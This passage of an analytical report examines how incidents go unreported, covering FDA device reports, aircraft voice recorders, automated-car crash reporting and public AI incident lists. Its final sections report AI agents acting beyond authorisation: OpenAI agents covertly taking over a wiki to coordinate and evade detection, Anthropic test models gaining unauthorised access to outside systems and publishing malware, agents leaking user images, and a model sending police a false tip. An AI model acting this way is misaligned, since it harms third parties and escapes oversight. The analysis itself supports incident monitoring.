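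MAUDE now includes summary reports, which are easy to misread because one report can cover many events. HealthDay's *Medical Device Adverse Event Reports Often Incomplete, Inaccurate* (2026) describes a study by Alyssa Zhou and colleagues of all the summary reports filed between July 2019 and June 2025. The 6,308 reports covered 159,503 events, an average of about 25 each, so counting reports instead of events would miss about 96% of these events. The number of summary reports grew from 808 in 2020 to 1,757 in 2024. Class III devices were involved in 91% of the events.

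An analyst who added up the number of events given in each report would still get the wrong total. In 694 reports the manufacturer wrongly stated that the report was not a summary, and in 423 it gave the number of events as one. These errors hid 11,902 events.

Many summaries also contain little information about what went wrong. In 57% of summaries the manufacturer identified no problem with the device or its use, and in 38% it coded the device problem as "insufficient information". An analyst searching MAUDE for a particular fault would miss these events, although they count as reported.

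Zhou and colleagues also found that 55% of summaries missed the 30-day deadline, a much higher share than Everhart and colleagues found for reports in general. The format may explain part of the difference. If a manufacturer sends summaries quarterly, an event from the first week of the quarter goes unreported for almost three months even when the summary is on time.

Individual reports can be nearly as uninformative. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found that manufacturers had evaluated the device in only 37% of the 5.1 million reports filed between 2015 and 2019, which is a rough check on whether they meet their duty to investigate. They often cannot examine the device because the hospital does not return it. *Real-World Experience With the Angio-Seal Closure Device*, a study of a device that seals punctured arteries, found that manufacturers got back only a minority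 of the reported devices, which made it harder to establish causes.

Each report has an event type, and manufacturers often file patient deaths as injuries or malfunctions, according to MedTech Dive's account of the BMJ article. Anyone who filters MAUDE for deaths would miss these cases, even if the written description makes clear that the patient died. The study by Everhart and colleagues, which counted 13,587 deaths, therefore probably undercounts the deaths described in the reports.

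### Reports about software and AI

Reports about AI-enabled devices go through the same system. By February 2026 the FDA had authorised at least 1,357 such devices, twice as many as by the end of 2022, according to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026). The reports include allegations that a heart monitor missed abnormal heartbeats and that an ultrasound device misidentified parts of a foetus.

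The TruDi Navigation System, which helps surgeons track their instruments inside a patient's head, shows how hard such reports are to interpret. The FDA received reports of seven malfunctions and one injury during the device's first three years or so on the market. In 2021 the manufacturer added a machine-learning algorithm, and the FDA has since received at least 100 reports of malfunctions and other adverse events. Reports from late 2021 to November 2025 describe injuries to at least 10 patients, and most allege that the system misled surgeons about where their instruments were.

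This is an increase from roughly 3 to 25 reports a year. As with the invented medicine in the previous section, the cause could be more use, more harm per operation or better reporting, and MAUDE does not record the number of operations. Two patients who had strokes have sued, alleging that the AI contributed, but Reuters could not verify their claims. Integra LifeSciences, which bought the system in 2024, says the reports show only that surgeons were using it when something went wrong, and that no credible evidence connects it or its AI to the injuries. The company is right that a report does not prove a cause, but the reports do not rule out the AI either, because the rule requires a report whenever a device may have contributed.

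MAUDE contains very few reports about standalone software. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* found 215 among the 5.1 million reports from 2015 to 2019, or about 1 in 24,000. That count excludes faults in software that is part of a larger machine, such as a pump or scanner. *Postmarket Safety Surveillance of FDA-Cleared Prescription Digital Therapeutics* found two reports up to April 2025 about apps that doctors prescribe as treatment, one of an injury and one of a malfunction without harm.

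Such small numbers could mean that few people use the products, that the products rarely cause harm, or that users and doctors seldom connect a bad outcome with software. Recalls are a partial check. Reuters cites a research letter that linked 60 AI-enabled devices to 182 recalls, 43% of them within a year of authorisation. According to the letter, this is about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules. Manufacturers and regulators are evidently finding faults in AI-enabled devices, so a lack of MAUDE reports about a product is weak evidence that it is safe.

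The reports that do exist have gaps. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* found that completeness varied greatly among four important fields in 943 reports about AI-enabled devices. It treated blank entries and "No Information" as missing but counted "Not applicable" as complete, which may overstate how complete the reports are.

Manufacturers and others can use the reporting form to describe software errors, such as the wrong location and the missed heartbeat in the examples above, and the form has a code for the type of device problem. It is harder to say whether an AI system's mistake counts as a malfunction. GAO gives the definition of a malfunction as a failure to meet a performance specification or otherwise perform as intended, and specifications include the claims on the product's label.

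Suppose a manufacturer claims its image-reading software detects 95% of tumours. Among 1,000 patients with tumours, the software will miss about 50 even when it performs as claimed. If an update reduces detection to 90%, the software will miss about 100, but each miss will look the same as before, so a hospital that discovers one missed tumour cannot tell whether the software has become worse.

If the missed tumour may have contributed to a death or serious injury, the manufacturer has to report the event even if the software did not malfunction. If a radiologist catches the mistake in time, the event is reportable only as a malfunction, and the manufacturer can argue that there was none. Such near misses are therefore especially likely to go unreported. Detecting the decline would require comparing the software's results with later diagnoses across many patients, which is a form of active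 surveillance.

### What the FDA changed in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025 about 180 employees of the FDA's device centre lost their jobs in government-wide cuts, though some later returned, according to AHCJ's *Medical device manufacturers often delay reporting adverse safety events, study says* (2025). Everhart expected the cuts to affect mainly the monitoring of devices already in use, because manufacturers' fees pay for many of the staff who review new ones. A year later, five current and former agency scientists told Reuters that the FDA was struggling to keep up with AI-enabled devices after losing key staff.

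On 11 March 2026 the agency launched the FDA Adverse Event Monitoring System (AEMS), a single platform for reports about all the products it regulates. In its announcement the FDA said it had been processing about 6 million reports a year in seven databases, which cost about $37 million a year to run. It expects to save about $120 million over five years. AEMS publishes reports as they arrive instead of quarterly, as the agency did before. The FDA planned to move MAUDE to the new platform in May 2026, but in October UA.News still described the transition as under way.

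Faster publication shortens the delay after a report reaches the FDA, but it does not address the 402,891 reports that manufacturers had held for more than six months, or the incidents that hospitals never report. The FDA also says AEMS is designed to improve the quality and consistency of data through standardisation, which could reduce empty or contradictory fields if the system rejects them.

AEMS may also make the data easier to misread. The Scientist's *The FDA's New Adverse Event Dashboard*, which is mainly about medicines, criticizes the public dashboard for providing counts without the amount of use needed to calculate a rate. The data also contain duplicates, and reports tend to rise after media coverage. With real-time publication, a burst of late reports or of reports prompted by publicity will appear on the dashboard before anyone has had time to explain it.

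### How far the replies go

The FDA mainly defends its reporting systems as a way to raise signals. In the AEMS announcement, it acknowledged that reports have limitations but said they can reveal patterns or clusters that point to unknown risks. On this view, MAUDE should not be expected to measure how often devices fail, and an analyst who needs a rate should use another source.

This is a reasonable answer to missing reports, provided that not too many are missing. Suppose that a new fault harms 50 patients in a year, and that each case has the same independent chance of reaching the FDA. If 10% of cases are reported, the agency can expect five reports, and the chance of receiving none is 0.9^50, or about 0.5%. If only 1% are reported, the chance of receiving none is 0.99^50, or about 61%. A signalling system can therefore work with far less complete reporting than a reliable rate would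 require, but it would often fail at the level that GAO found for 1984. It would also fail for any kind of incident that staff consistently overlooked, because each case would have almost no chance of being reported.

The same defence does not apply to late or empty reports. A warning is useful only if it arrives before the harm has spread, and analysts cannot recognise a cluster of similar faults if the reports do not name the fault. MedTech Dive reports that Philips recalled more than 15 million sleep apnoea machines and ventilators in 2021 because foam inside them was breaking down. The Pittsburgh Post-Gazette and ProPublica found that the company had accumulated thousands of reports before it notified the FDA.

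Manufacturers explain the delays differently, saying that they sometimes learn of events late or need time to check them. Everhart and colleagues accept that verification could account for some of the delay. But they count from the date the manufacturer was notified, so late news from a hospital cannot make a report late by their measure. The need to verify doesn't justify missing the deadline either, because the rule allows a manufacturer to file an incomplete report and add to it later.

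A BD spokesperson told MedTech Dive that the company's late reports came from a review of 2 million service records going back to 2018, not from customer complaints that it had been slow to pass on. BD says it carried out the review in connection with an inspection in March 2020 and has since improved its IT and quality management systems. If this account is right, the company had the information but had not recognised the events as reportable, much like the hospital staff in the previous section. That would explain why so many reports arrived late and together. Whether holding unexamined service records starts the 30-day reporting period depends on the legal meaning of "becomes aware".

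Everhart and colleagues propose a mandatory field for the notification date, because 685,094 reports lacked a valid one. They also propose warning letters, penalties and a public list of late reporters to give manufacturers a reason to file promptly. These measures would not reveal an incident that a manufacturer has not noticed, so the researchers also want insurance claims and electronic health records to include each device's unique identifier. Analysts could then search routine medical data for harm without waiting for a manufacturer or hospital to report it.

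## Vehicles and aircraft that record their own accidents

Searching routine data for harm works only if the data exist. Airliners and many newer cars log their own operation, which makes them the closest existing parallel to a logged AI system. Their history shows how much automatic recording reduces undercounting.

### The two-hour loop

Investigators use an aircraft's cockpit voice recorder to hear what the pilots said to each other and to air traffic control. They can also use background noises to work out engine speed or the moment a system failed. Recorders in 1966 held 30 minutes of sound, and US rules later raised the minimum to two hours. A recorder starts when the aircraft powers up, and once its memory is full it records over the oldest sound.

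The Federal Aviation Administration's rule *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production* (2026) explains that a catastrophic accident usually cuts the aircraft's electrical power, which stops the recorder and preserves the preceding two hours. After a less severe event, the power usually stays on, and the recorder keeps recording over older audio until the crew switch it off. It is therefore most likely to erase recordings of near misses and of accidents that everyone survived.

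On 5 January 2024 a door plug, a panel that fills an unused door opening, blew out of an Alaska Airlines Boeing 737 MAX 9 soon after it left Portland, Oregon. The pilots landed safely, but nobody stopped the cockpit voice recorder in time, and it recorded over the event. Investigators had the aircraft and the crew's recollections, but could not hear what the pilots had said to each other.

In July 2017, an Air Canada crew cleared to land on a runway in San Francisco lined up with a parallel taxiway instead. Their Airbus descended to 100 feet and flew over two aircraft on the taxiway before it climbed away. By the time the airline's officials learned how serious the incident was, the cockpit voice recorder had overwritten its recording of the approach. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates US transport accidents, still identified several serious safety issues,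 but it had no direct evidence of how the pilots made their decisions or how tired they were.

The NTSB's 2018 report lists 14 events between 2003 and 2018 in which recorders had erased the relevant audio. In January 2024, the board wrote that lost recordings had hampered at least 14 more investigations since then. These counts exclude events that nobody reported to investigators.

### From 2 hours to 25

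A recording of an incident survives if someone stops the recorder before the aircraft's time under power since the incident exceeds the length of the loop. On an aircraft powered up for 12 hours a day, a two-hour loop erases an incident during the next flight or two, while a 25-hour loop keeps it for about two days. The longer loop would cover the cases the FAA describes in which a crew had a reportable incident on the first leg of a trip and flew several more legs before anyone reported it. It would not preserve the recording of an incident that comes to light a week later.

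International standards have called for 25-hour recorders on large commercial aircraft built since January 2021. The US Congress followed with a law in May 2024, and the FAA issued its rule in February 2026. The FAA's *25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorder (CVR) Requirement, New Aircraft Production; Correction Amendment* (2026) fixed only typographical, grammatical and formatting errors. The table gives the dates in the FAA's *Requirements for Aircraft to be Equipped with 25-Hour Cockpit Voice Recorders (CVR)*, an August 2026 notice to operators. The second and third rows apply only to aircraft that must already carry a recorder.

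| Aircraft | When the 25-hour duty applies |
|---|---|
| New aircraft in airline service, or of an airliner type with 30 or more seats | If built on or after 16 May 2025 |
| Other new aircraft of 27,000 kg or more with 29 or fewer seats | If built on or after 2 February 2027 |
| Other new aircraft below 27,000 kg | If built on or after 2 February 2029 |
| Existing airliners | By 16 May 2030 |

The duty to refit existing airliners comes directly from the 2024 law, so it needs no further FAA rule. Until 2030, however, a US airliner built before May 2025 may still have a cockpit voice recorder that keeps only the last two hours of audio.

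The obstacle to longer recordings was the cost of replacing working recorders rather than adding memory. The FAA estimates that installing a 25-hour recorder in a new aircraft costs at most $5,209 more than installing a two-hour one. Replacing a working recorder means buying a new unit for about $25,000, or roughly $582 million for the 23,273 aircraft the agency counted. The NTSB put the number of aircraft at 13,500, which would reduce the total to about $338 million, and the recorder manufacturer L3Harris estimated even fewer aircraft.

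Pilots objected on privacy grounds. Their unions feared that recordings would leak, and some commenters expected airlines to use them to discipline crews, or foreign prosecutors to use them to bring charges. A 25-hour loop also holds recordings of earlier flights unrelated to the incident. The Teamsters union and several individuals argued that pilots who expect an employer to listen will speak less freely, which could lead to mishaps.

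The FAA replied that its regulations bar it from using recordings to fine pilots or act against their licences. It also acknowledged that it has no authority over what an airline does with a recorder once the airline gets it back, and told pilots to raise that concern with the airlines. The reply therefore doesn't resolve pilots' fear of how their employers might use the recordings. However, pilots are already recorded on every flight. The longer loop only keeps their words for longer, so any loss of candour would have to come from the greater chance that someone later listens.

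### Reports that carry protection from penalties

Pilots also notice hazards that recorders do not capture, such as a confusing chart or an instruction they almost misheard. The United States collects reports of these hazards through the Aviation Safety Reporting System, which NASA has run for the FAA since 1976. Pilots, controllers, mechanics and others report in confidence, and NASA removes their names before sharing the reports. If someone breaks a rule inadvertently and files a report within 10 days, the FAA will generally waive the penalty, though it may still record the violation. The protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

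The FAA gives up penalties it might have imposed, and in return it learns of events it would otherwise seldom hear about, from the people who can explain them. Wei and Heim write that people will not volunteer reports to an agency that may fine them, so systems for learning and systems for accountability tend to need opposite designs, and few systems manage to be both. They count at least eight voluntary FAA programmes, for groups including dispatchers and flight attendants.

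Offering pilots protection in exchange for reports probably skews which events they report. A pilot who suspects that air traffic control saw a mistake has more reason to seek protection than one who is sure that nobody did. Reports of rule-breaking may therefore over-represent events that could have been recorded another way.

### Crash reports for automated cars

Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, has required companies it names to report certain crashes involving two kinds of technology. An automated driving system, such as the one in a robotaxi, does all the driving within set limits. A Level 2 driver-assistance system steers and controls speed, but the driver must pay attention throughout.

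The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), was issued in April 2025, took effect that June, and runs until April 2028. A crash counts if the system was engaged, or an attempt to engage it failed, at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end. A company therefore cannot leave out a crash just because its system handed control back to the driver shortly before impact.

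| Result of the crash | Automated driving | Level 2 assistance | Report due |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death, transport to hospital, airbag deployment, or a person outside a car struck | Yes | Yes | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Vehicle towed away | Yes | No | 5 calendar days after notice |
| Only property damage, above $1,000 | Yes | No | 15th of the following month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | If the vehicle crashed alone or struck something | No | 15th of the following month |

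Notice includes information from any source, such as a lawsuit or a news story, whether or not the company has verified it. A company that reports late, incompletely or untruthfully risks a civil penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, capped at about $139 million for a related series of violations.

The 2025 amendment lengthened the shortest deadline from one day to five and cut several duties. NHTSA estimated that the total annual workload for companies fell from 31,319 hours to 19,208. But two of the cuts removed ways to check completeness. Companies previously had to send a report every month even if they had no crashes. Without these monthly reports, a company that had no crashes looks the same as one that ignored the order. GAO had the same difficulty with device manufacturers that filed no reports. Earlier versions also required several companies, for example a carmaker and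 its software supplier, to report the same crash. Now one report is generally enough unless another company has different information. This saves work and reduces double counting, but it removes an overlap that could have shown how often one of the companies missed a crash.

NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a May notice, keeps the order as it is for now and announces a plan to make it a regulation. NHTSA is also seeking White House budget office approval to continue the data collection for three more years. Some commenters wanted companies to report near misses, and others wanted independent verification. NHTSA declined to require near-miss reports because of the burden. If a robotaxi stops just short of a cyclist, it may have a detailed log of the event, but the order doesn't require its operator to report it.

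NHTSA answered that an extra verification step would delay the reports, which are valuable because they arrive while the evidence is fresh. It compares company reports with police reports, news coverage and consumer complaints to see whether companies are reporting what they should. This can reveal a missing crash, but a police officer may not know whether a driver-assistance system was on. If NHTSA matched the sources systematically, it could also estimate how many crashes are missing from all of them, though the cautions about overlapping lists would apply.

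### Why the best-instrumented cars can look the most dangerous

Some cars send data to their maker over a remote link, known as telemetry, within moments of a crash. Others have no such link, or record little about whether driver assistance was on, and their makers may learn of a crash only if the owner complains. The web page accompanying NHTSA's data, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, warns that makers with advanced telemetry may report more crashes simply because they learn of more.

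In a hypothetical example, cars from two makers cover the same distance. Maker A's cars have 50 reportable crashes and maker B's have 100, so A's are twice as safe. A learns of 90% of its crashes because its cars transmit crash data, while B relies on customer reports and learns of only 20%. A therefore reports 45 crashes and B reports 20, which makes the safer cars appear more than twice as dangerous. Dividing by distance would not correct this, because the distances are equal and the error comes entirely from the makers learning of different shares of their crashes.

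Tesla has used this kind of argument in its own defence. Engadget's *Trump’s team reportedly wants to end NHTSA reporting requirement for car crashes*, written after the 2024 election, cites a Reuters report that the company thought the crash data could mislead consumers. Tesla had reported more than 1,500 crashes and accounted for 40 of the 45 fatal crashes. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor, told Reuters that Tesla had more cars with driver assistance on the road than other companies and collected more real-time data.

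Both explanations are plausible, but the second probably explains less of Tesla's share of fatal crashes than of minor ones. Police, reporters and lawyers usually look into a death, so a maker without telemetry is likely to hear of it eventually. The maker may still never learn that driver assistance was on, in which case the crash stays out of the data. The published counts cannot show how much of Tesla's share reflects more driving, better detection or greater danger, because companies do not have to submit fleet sizes or mileage. NHTSA has refused to require those figures, saying that the order is meant to give early warning, not to compare companies.

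The same bias affects comparisons between the two technologies. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reports a year about automated driving systems and 3,704 about Level 2 systems, even though millions of vehicles have Level 2 systems. This is partly because minor crashes are reportable only for automated driving systems. Automated vehicles also tend to record and transmit more data, while most Level 2 cars belong to private owners whose crashes the manufacturer may never learn about.

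Telemetry also improves the first report. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their five-day reports about Level 2 systems but only 4% of those about automated driving. The lower figure fits the agency's view that automated vehicles can generally supply detail from the start, but it could also mean that some companies learn nothing further. After its first report, a company must pass on certain new information it receives but does not have to look for more, whereas a medical device manufacturer has to investigate. A carmaker can therefore comply with the order while knowing little about its own crashes. If it improves its telemetry, it takes on more duties and its total looks worse.

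### Two companies that held the data

US carmakers must send NHTSA regular early-warning data, including claims that a vehicle caused a death or injury. Over about 11 years Honda left out 1,729 such claims, a failure that did not depend on telemetry. In January 2015 NHTSA announced penalties of $70 million, half for these omissions and half for other missing data. Honda blamed data-entry errors, programming errors and too narrow a reading of which claims it had to report.

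The company had received every one of these claims, and federal rules require manufacturers to keep such records for years. The claims were lost between one company database and another, at the stage of recognizing and reporting them. The Standing General Order would leave less room for a narrow reading, because its definition of notice covers any form, including claims and lawsuits. Even with that broad definition, someone would have to compare the claims in the company's files with those in its reports to catch a programming error.

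The second case involved reports that omitted part of a single crash. On 2 October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. Its cameras recorded the dragging, and Cruise staff knew of it by the next day, but the company's first reports to NHTSA described only the collision. In 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million, and it later admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report.

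A count of reported crashes would have included this one, since a report was filed for the right event. But the report lacked the evidence of a fault in the automated system. A human driver had caused the first impact, and the automated system then drove off with a person under the car. An engineer who read only the first reports would have had no reason to look for that fault.

### What recording changes in the product

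Automatic recording raises the first two terms of the completeness product, trace and detection. In the earlier invented example, companies reported 108 of 1,000 AI incidents. Suppose recording raises trace from 60% to 100% and detection from 50% to 90%, while recognition stays at 40% and reporting at 90%. Reports triple to 324, but 676 incidents still go unreported. Nobody detects 100 of them, staff fail to recognise 540, and companies withhold 36.

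Many car crashes have a physical signature, such as an airbag deploying, that a computer can flag without anyone's judgement. This partly solves the problem of recognising incidents. NHTSA says it made its definition of a crash broad and objective to spare companies subjective decisions. The cockpit sound during the Air Canada approach had no comparable signature, so someone had to realise what had nearly happened. Many AI incidents, such as the fabricated tip to the Philadelphia police, are more like the Air Canada approach in that someone has to recognise them.

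A log can be used to prove that its owner left something out, but it does not make the owner candid, as the Cruise case shows. The risk of exposure deters a company only if someone outside it can obtain the log before it is erased. A longer recording loop keeps every record longer, whereas a rule that stops deletion as soon as anyone suspects an incident protects the evidence that matters. The rule works only if someone suspects the incident before the loop overwrites the record. OpenAI took up to 54 days to find the intrusion into Australia's Medicare portal, and a 25-hour loop would have erased the record long before then.

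## How many AI incidents go unrecorded

An AI developer can hold a complete log of an incident that nobody outside the company knows about. Most public counts of AI incidents come from lists that volunteers, researchers or security companies compile from news stories and other published accounts, so these lists omit unpublished incidents. In 2026 several organisations searched their old records and found incidents that had not been made public.

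### What the public lists contain

The AI Incident Database is a crowdsourced collection of news reports, grouped by incident. In October 2025 it contained 1,200 incidents and 5,300 reports, according to Abraham and colleagues. *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it*, a Help Net Security article about Stanford University's annual AI Index, says the database recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, an increase of 55%.

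The same article gives much higher numbers for a monitor of AI incidents and hazards run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The monitor's monthly count reached 435 at the start of 2026 and averaged more than 300 over recent months. At 300 a month, the monitor would match the AI Incident Database's total for all of 2025 in about five weeks.

Duplicate entries may explain some of this gap. AI software writes the monitor's summaries and can produce several for one event. In September 2026 the monitor listed at least three entries about OpenAI agents taking over DSEwiki, a dormant German wiki for programmers. The agents posted there between May and July 2026, but OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Programming Wiki to Evade Detection* (2026) dates the start to May 2023, and OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Hijack German Wiki for Covert Coordination* (2026) dates the takeover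 to spring 2024. A third, OECD's *OpenAI AI Agents Orchestrate Unauthorized Takeover of German Wiki* (2026), combines the takeover with the attack on Hugging Face.

The monitor also lists hazards, where harm is credible but has not happened. For example, OECD's *OpenAI CEO Warns of ChatGPT Agent Data Disclosure Risks* (2025) records a chief executive's warning. The warning would not count as even a near miss in aviation, because nothing had gone wrong.

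Lists that cover only AI agents are smaller, but their counts also differ. By October 2026, the Vienna Agentic Incidents Database had recorded 30 incidents since 2022, including deleted files, intrusions and financial transactions, according to ITWeb. IT Brew's *What does good rogue agent disclosure etiquette look like?* describes a ledger in which Manifold Security, an AI security company, lists 59 publicly reported incidents from July 2025 to September 2026. In these incidents, agents took harmful actions that their operators did not intend.

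The Orca AI Incident Archive, which opened in September 2026, has 354 records. Mynavi News' *AIエージェントのセキュリティ事案354件、実被害は127件* (2026) reports that only 138 are incidents. The rest are 85 pieces of research, 70 policy developments, 46 vulnerabilities and 15 threat reports. The archive has confirmed harm in 127 records. The number of agent incidents could be given as 30, 59, 138 or 354, depending on what is counted.

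### Which incidents reach a list

Abraham and colleagues note that the AI Incident Database captures what the media report, so it contains too few minor events and too many high-profile ones. The DSEwiki episode shows how much the recording of an event depends on whether it is news. According to a timeline by the software developer Willison, a human moderator noticed the AI agents' posts on 2 June and cleaned them up as spam. Later that month, the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week.

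Few journalists would be interested in spam on a wiki that had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. The spam became news on 4 September, when researchers led by the Nightingale Collective published a report linking roughly 17,000 posts to OpenAI's agents. The moderator had deleted many of the pages, but the researchers rebuilt them from the wiki's edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). In terms of the completeness product, someone detected the event within days, but nobody outside OpenAI publicly recognised it as an AI incident for three months.

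Newspapers may cover the first AI agent that deletes a customer's database and ignore the fiftieth, although the harm is the same. Incident counts based on news coverage could therefore level off while the actual number keeps increasing.

Language also limits coverage, because volunteers are unlikely to submit stories they cannot read. The OECD monitor partly avoids this problem. For instance, its entry on the chief executive's warning draws on German and Japanese articles.

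### A check against mandatory reports

Abraham and colleagues could compare the AI Incident Database with an official record for autonomous vehicles, because California requires companies that test these vehicles on public roads to report collisions within ten days. From January 2019 to February 2025, companies reported up to 22 collisions a month, while the database never had more than 4 incidents in a month. The database had none in 54% of the months compared, although according to the paper, companies reported at least one collision every month.

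The two series did not rise and fall together either. Their correlation was 0.12, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 means a perfect positive one. Shifting one series by up to six months to allow for slow reporting did not produce a statistically significant match. A statistical test also found changes in the level of mandatory reports in early 2020, late 2021 and mid-2023, with no corresponding changes in the database.

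This comparison does not estimate completeness, because it uses monthly totals without matching individual cases and the two sources cover different events. A minor scrape in San Francisco belongs in the official record but may not count as an AI incident, and the news-based database includes incidents outside California. Still, a regulator with only that database could not have told when collisions became more or less common. Journalists follow self-driving cars closely, so coverage is probably worse for systems that work out of public view, such as an agent running inside a company.

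### What organisations found when they looked back

After OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach in July 2026, Anthropic searched 141,006 past cybersecurity test runs in which its models could have reached the internet. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three incidents in which a model gained unauthorised access to an outside organisation's real systems. The incidents involved six runs, four of which affected the same organisation, and the earliest dated from April. Anthropic began the search on 23 July and had identified all three incidents by the next day. The evidence had been in its logs for up to about three months.

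Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic could reach had noticed anything. In one incident, a malicious software package that a model had published ran on 15 real systems before the public registry's security software removed it, about an hour after publication. The registry probably recorded that it had removed malware, but Anthropic had to tell the registry's staff about the incident, which suggests that the record didn't identify an AI model as the source.

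OpenAI disclosed on 25 September that its review of past agent activity had found 53 instances in which agents posted ChatGPT users' images on image-hosting sites. Gulf News' *OpenAI agents leaked 53 ChatGPT-user images onto the internet* reports that this happened without the company's knowledge and that OpenAI did not say when. A person briefed on the review told Reuters that OpenAI had identified about two dozen incidents of all kinds by mid-September, and the number has since risen. The 53 images could therefore count as one incident or as 53.

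OpenAI said it could not notify the users whose images had leaked. It had anonymised the images before using them in training, and PetaPixel's *OpenAI Says Agents Leaked 53 Private Images From ChatGPT Users* (2026) quotes the company as saying that its technical approach and privacy policy prevent it from "reassociating" them with users. Anonymisation protected the users' identities, but it also means nobody can ask them to confirm or correct OpenAI's account.

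The Wikimedia Foundation, which hosts Wikipedia, checked its own records for OpenAI agents after other sites had found them. Help Net Security's *Rogue OpenAI agents made unauthorized Wikipedia edits and millions of requests* (2026) reports that the foundation found millions of automated requests and some unauthorised edits, almost all in test areas. It also found hundreds of thousands of queries to a data service, and these queries may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The foundation complained about the effort it took to investigate and attribute this activity. Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026) links to the list of edits that the foundation published. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI agents allegedly tried to hack Wikipedia tools, flooded its systems*, OpenAI was reviewing the activity with Wikimedia but had not verified any connection with the outage.

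| Incident | When it happened | Who noticed first | First public disclosure | Testing or deployment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic models gain access to three organisations | From April 2026 | Anthropic, on 23 and 24 July | 30 July, by Anthropic | Testing |
| OpenAI agents take over DSEwiki | May to July 2026 | A wiki moderator, who treated it as spam | 4 September, by researchers and Reuters | Apparently testing |
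| OpenAI agents post 53 user images | Not disclosed | OpenAI, in its review | 25 September, by OpenAI | Research environment, with data from a public product |
| OpenAI agents edit and query Wikimedia sites | Possibly May 2026 for the outage, other dates unclear | Wikimedia | 5 October, by Wikimedia | Not stated |

The DSEwiki entry relies on Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026), which reports that the agents were trading answers on a timed test. Digital Trends' *AI giants are probing ‘tens of thousands’ of security incidents* reports that Google has also disclosed similar security incidents.

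Anthropic's earliest incident went unreported in the news for at least three months, so no list compiled from news could have included it during that time. The later discoveries therefore prove that the lists were incomplete, but not by how much, because a search finds only what its scope and criteria allow. Anthropic's July review, for example, did not find the false murder tip that one of the company's models had sent to Philadelphia police five days before the review began.

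The number of undiscovered incidents may also differ between developers. After Anthropic's announcement, the law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days do not establish an industry pattern. A developer that searches its logs thoroughly and publishes the results will look worse than one that does neither, just as carmakers with good telemetry report more crashes.

Unnamed sources give a much larger number. According to an Axios report cited by Digital Trends, OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers are investigating "tens of thousands" of incidents. Some of these are routine internal tests of a model's safeguards, and until someone separates those out, the figure is little help in estimating how many incidents are missing from the lists.

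### What a two-list estimate would need

The public lists are poorly suited to a two-list estimate because they count different things. An analyst would also need each entry to give the correct date, the affected party and the AI system in order to match entries across lists. An analyst who relied on the dates in the OECD's first two DSEwiki entries would fail to match them with another list's entry for the same event, and the estimate would be too high.

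At least one of the lists would also have to come from a source other than news. The websites that OpenAI's agents used as message boards might make a good test case, because two groups can search for them in different ways. Independent researchers search the public web for traces, and they found at least 10 sites beyond DSEwiki, according to a Reuters report carried by Euronext. One was a schoolteacher's chemistry wiki that agents had edited nearly 30 times (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI can search its own logs, but it did not directly answer when Reuters asked how many sites its agents had used.

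Suppose the researchers list 12 sites, OpenAI lists 40, and 8 appear on both lists. The simple formula gives an estimated total of 12 × 40 / 8 = 60 sites. Together the lists contain 44 different sites, so about 16 would be on neither. To keep the lists independent, OpenAI would have to finish its list before looking at the researchers' findings.

The same approach could test how well a company searches its own logs. Anthropic said in July that it was discussing an outside review with METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The review would include access to all the transcripts. If METR's reviewers searched them before learning which runs Anthropic had flagged, the overlap between the two searches would indicate how many incidents both had missed. The estimate would be very uncertain because only six affected runs are known so far.

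### Whether news coverage exaggerates the danger

The newsletter AI Central argues that news coverage makes AI incidents look far more common than they are. It compares them to plane crashes, which dominate the news because they are rare and dramatic, and notes that the many times AI systems work normally go unreported. It also points out that several of the 2026 incidents did little damage. Wikimedia, for instance, found no evidence that anyone had compromised its systems or data.

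This is a fair criticism of the impression headlines create, but the newsletter gives no figure for how often AI systems cause incidents, and it covers only incidents that have come to light. Its claim that the rate is low can be true even if most incidents go unrecorded. Suppose that people run 100 million agent sessions in a year and the lists contain 40 incidents. If the lists are complete, there is one incident per 2.5 million sessions. If they contain only 1% of incidents, there are 4,000 incidents, or one per 25,000 sessions, and 99.996% of sessions still pass without an incident.

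To tell which case is closer to the truth, researchers need both an estimate of completeness and a denominator. Some tests provide a denominator. Anthropic's six runs out of 141,006 amount to about 1 in 23,500. In July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute ran 122 tests of advanced agents and found unauthorised real-world actions in 10 of them, or 8%, according to the Eurasia Review opinion piece *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*.

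The British rate is almost 2,000 times higher, but the agents were not necessarily that much more dangerous. The institute deliberately allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, whereas Anthropic's test environments were supposed to be sealed. The institute also counted any unauthorised action in the real world, while Anthropic's three incidents all involved access to an organisation's systems. Neither rate applies to products in public use, which run with more safeguards and usually on more ordinary tasks.

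Incident counts for autonomous vehicles can be more informative when compared with miles driven. Abraham and colleagues found that the monthly number of incidents hardly changed between December 2020 and November 2024, while the number per million miles tended to fall, though the decline was not statistically significant. Calculating a similar rate for general-purpose AI would require developers to publish figures on use, but they have become less open overall. The average score in the Foundation Model Transparency Index fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, according to Help Net Security's account of the AI Index, with lower scores for information about what happens after deployment.

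### What developers publish about reporting

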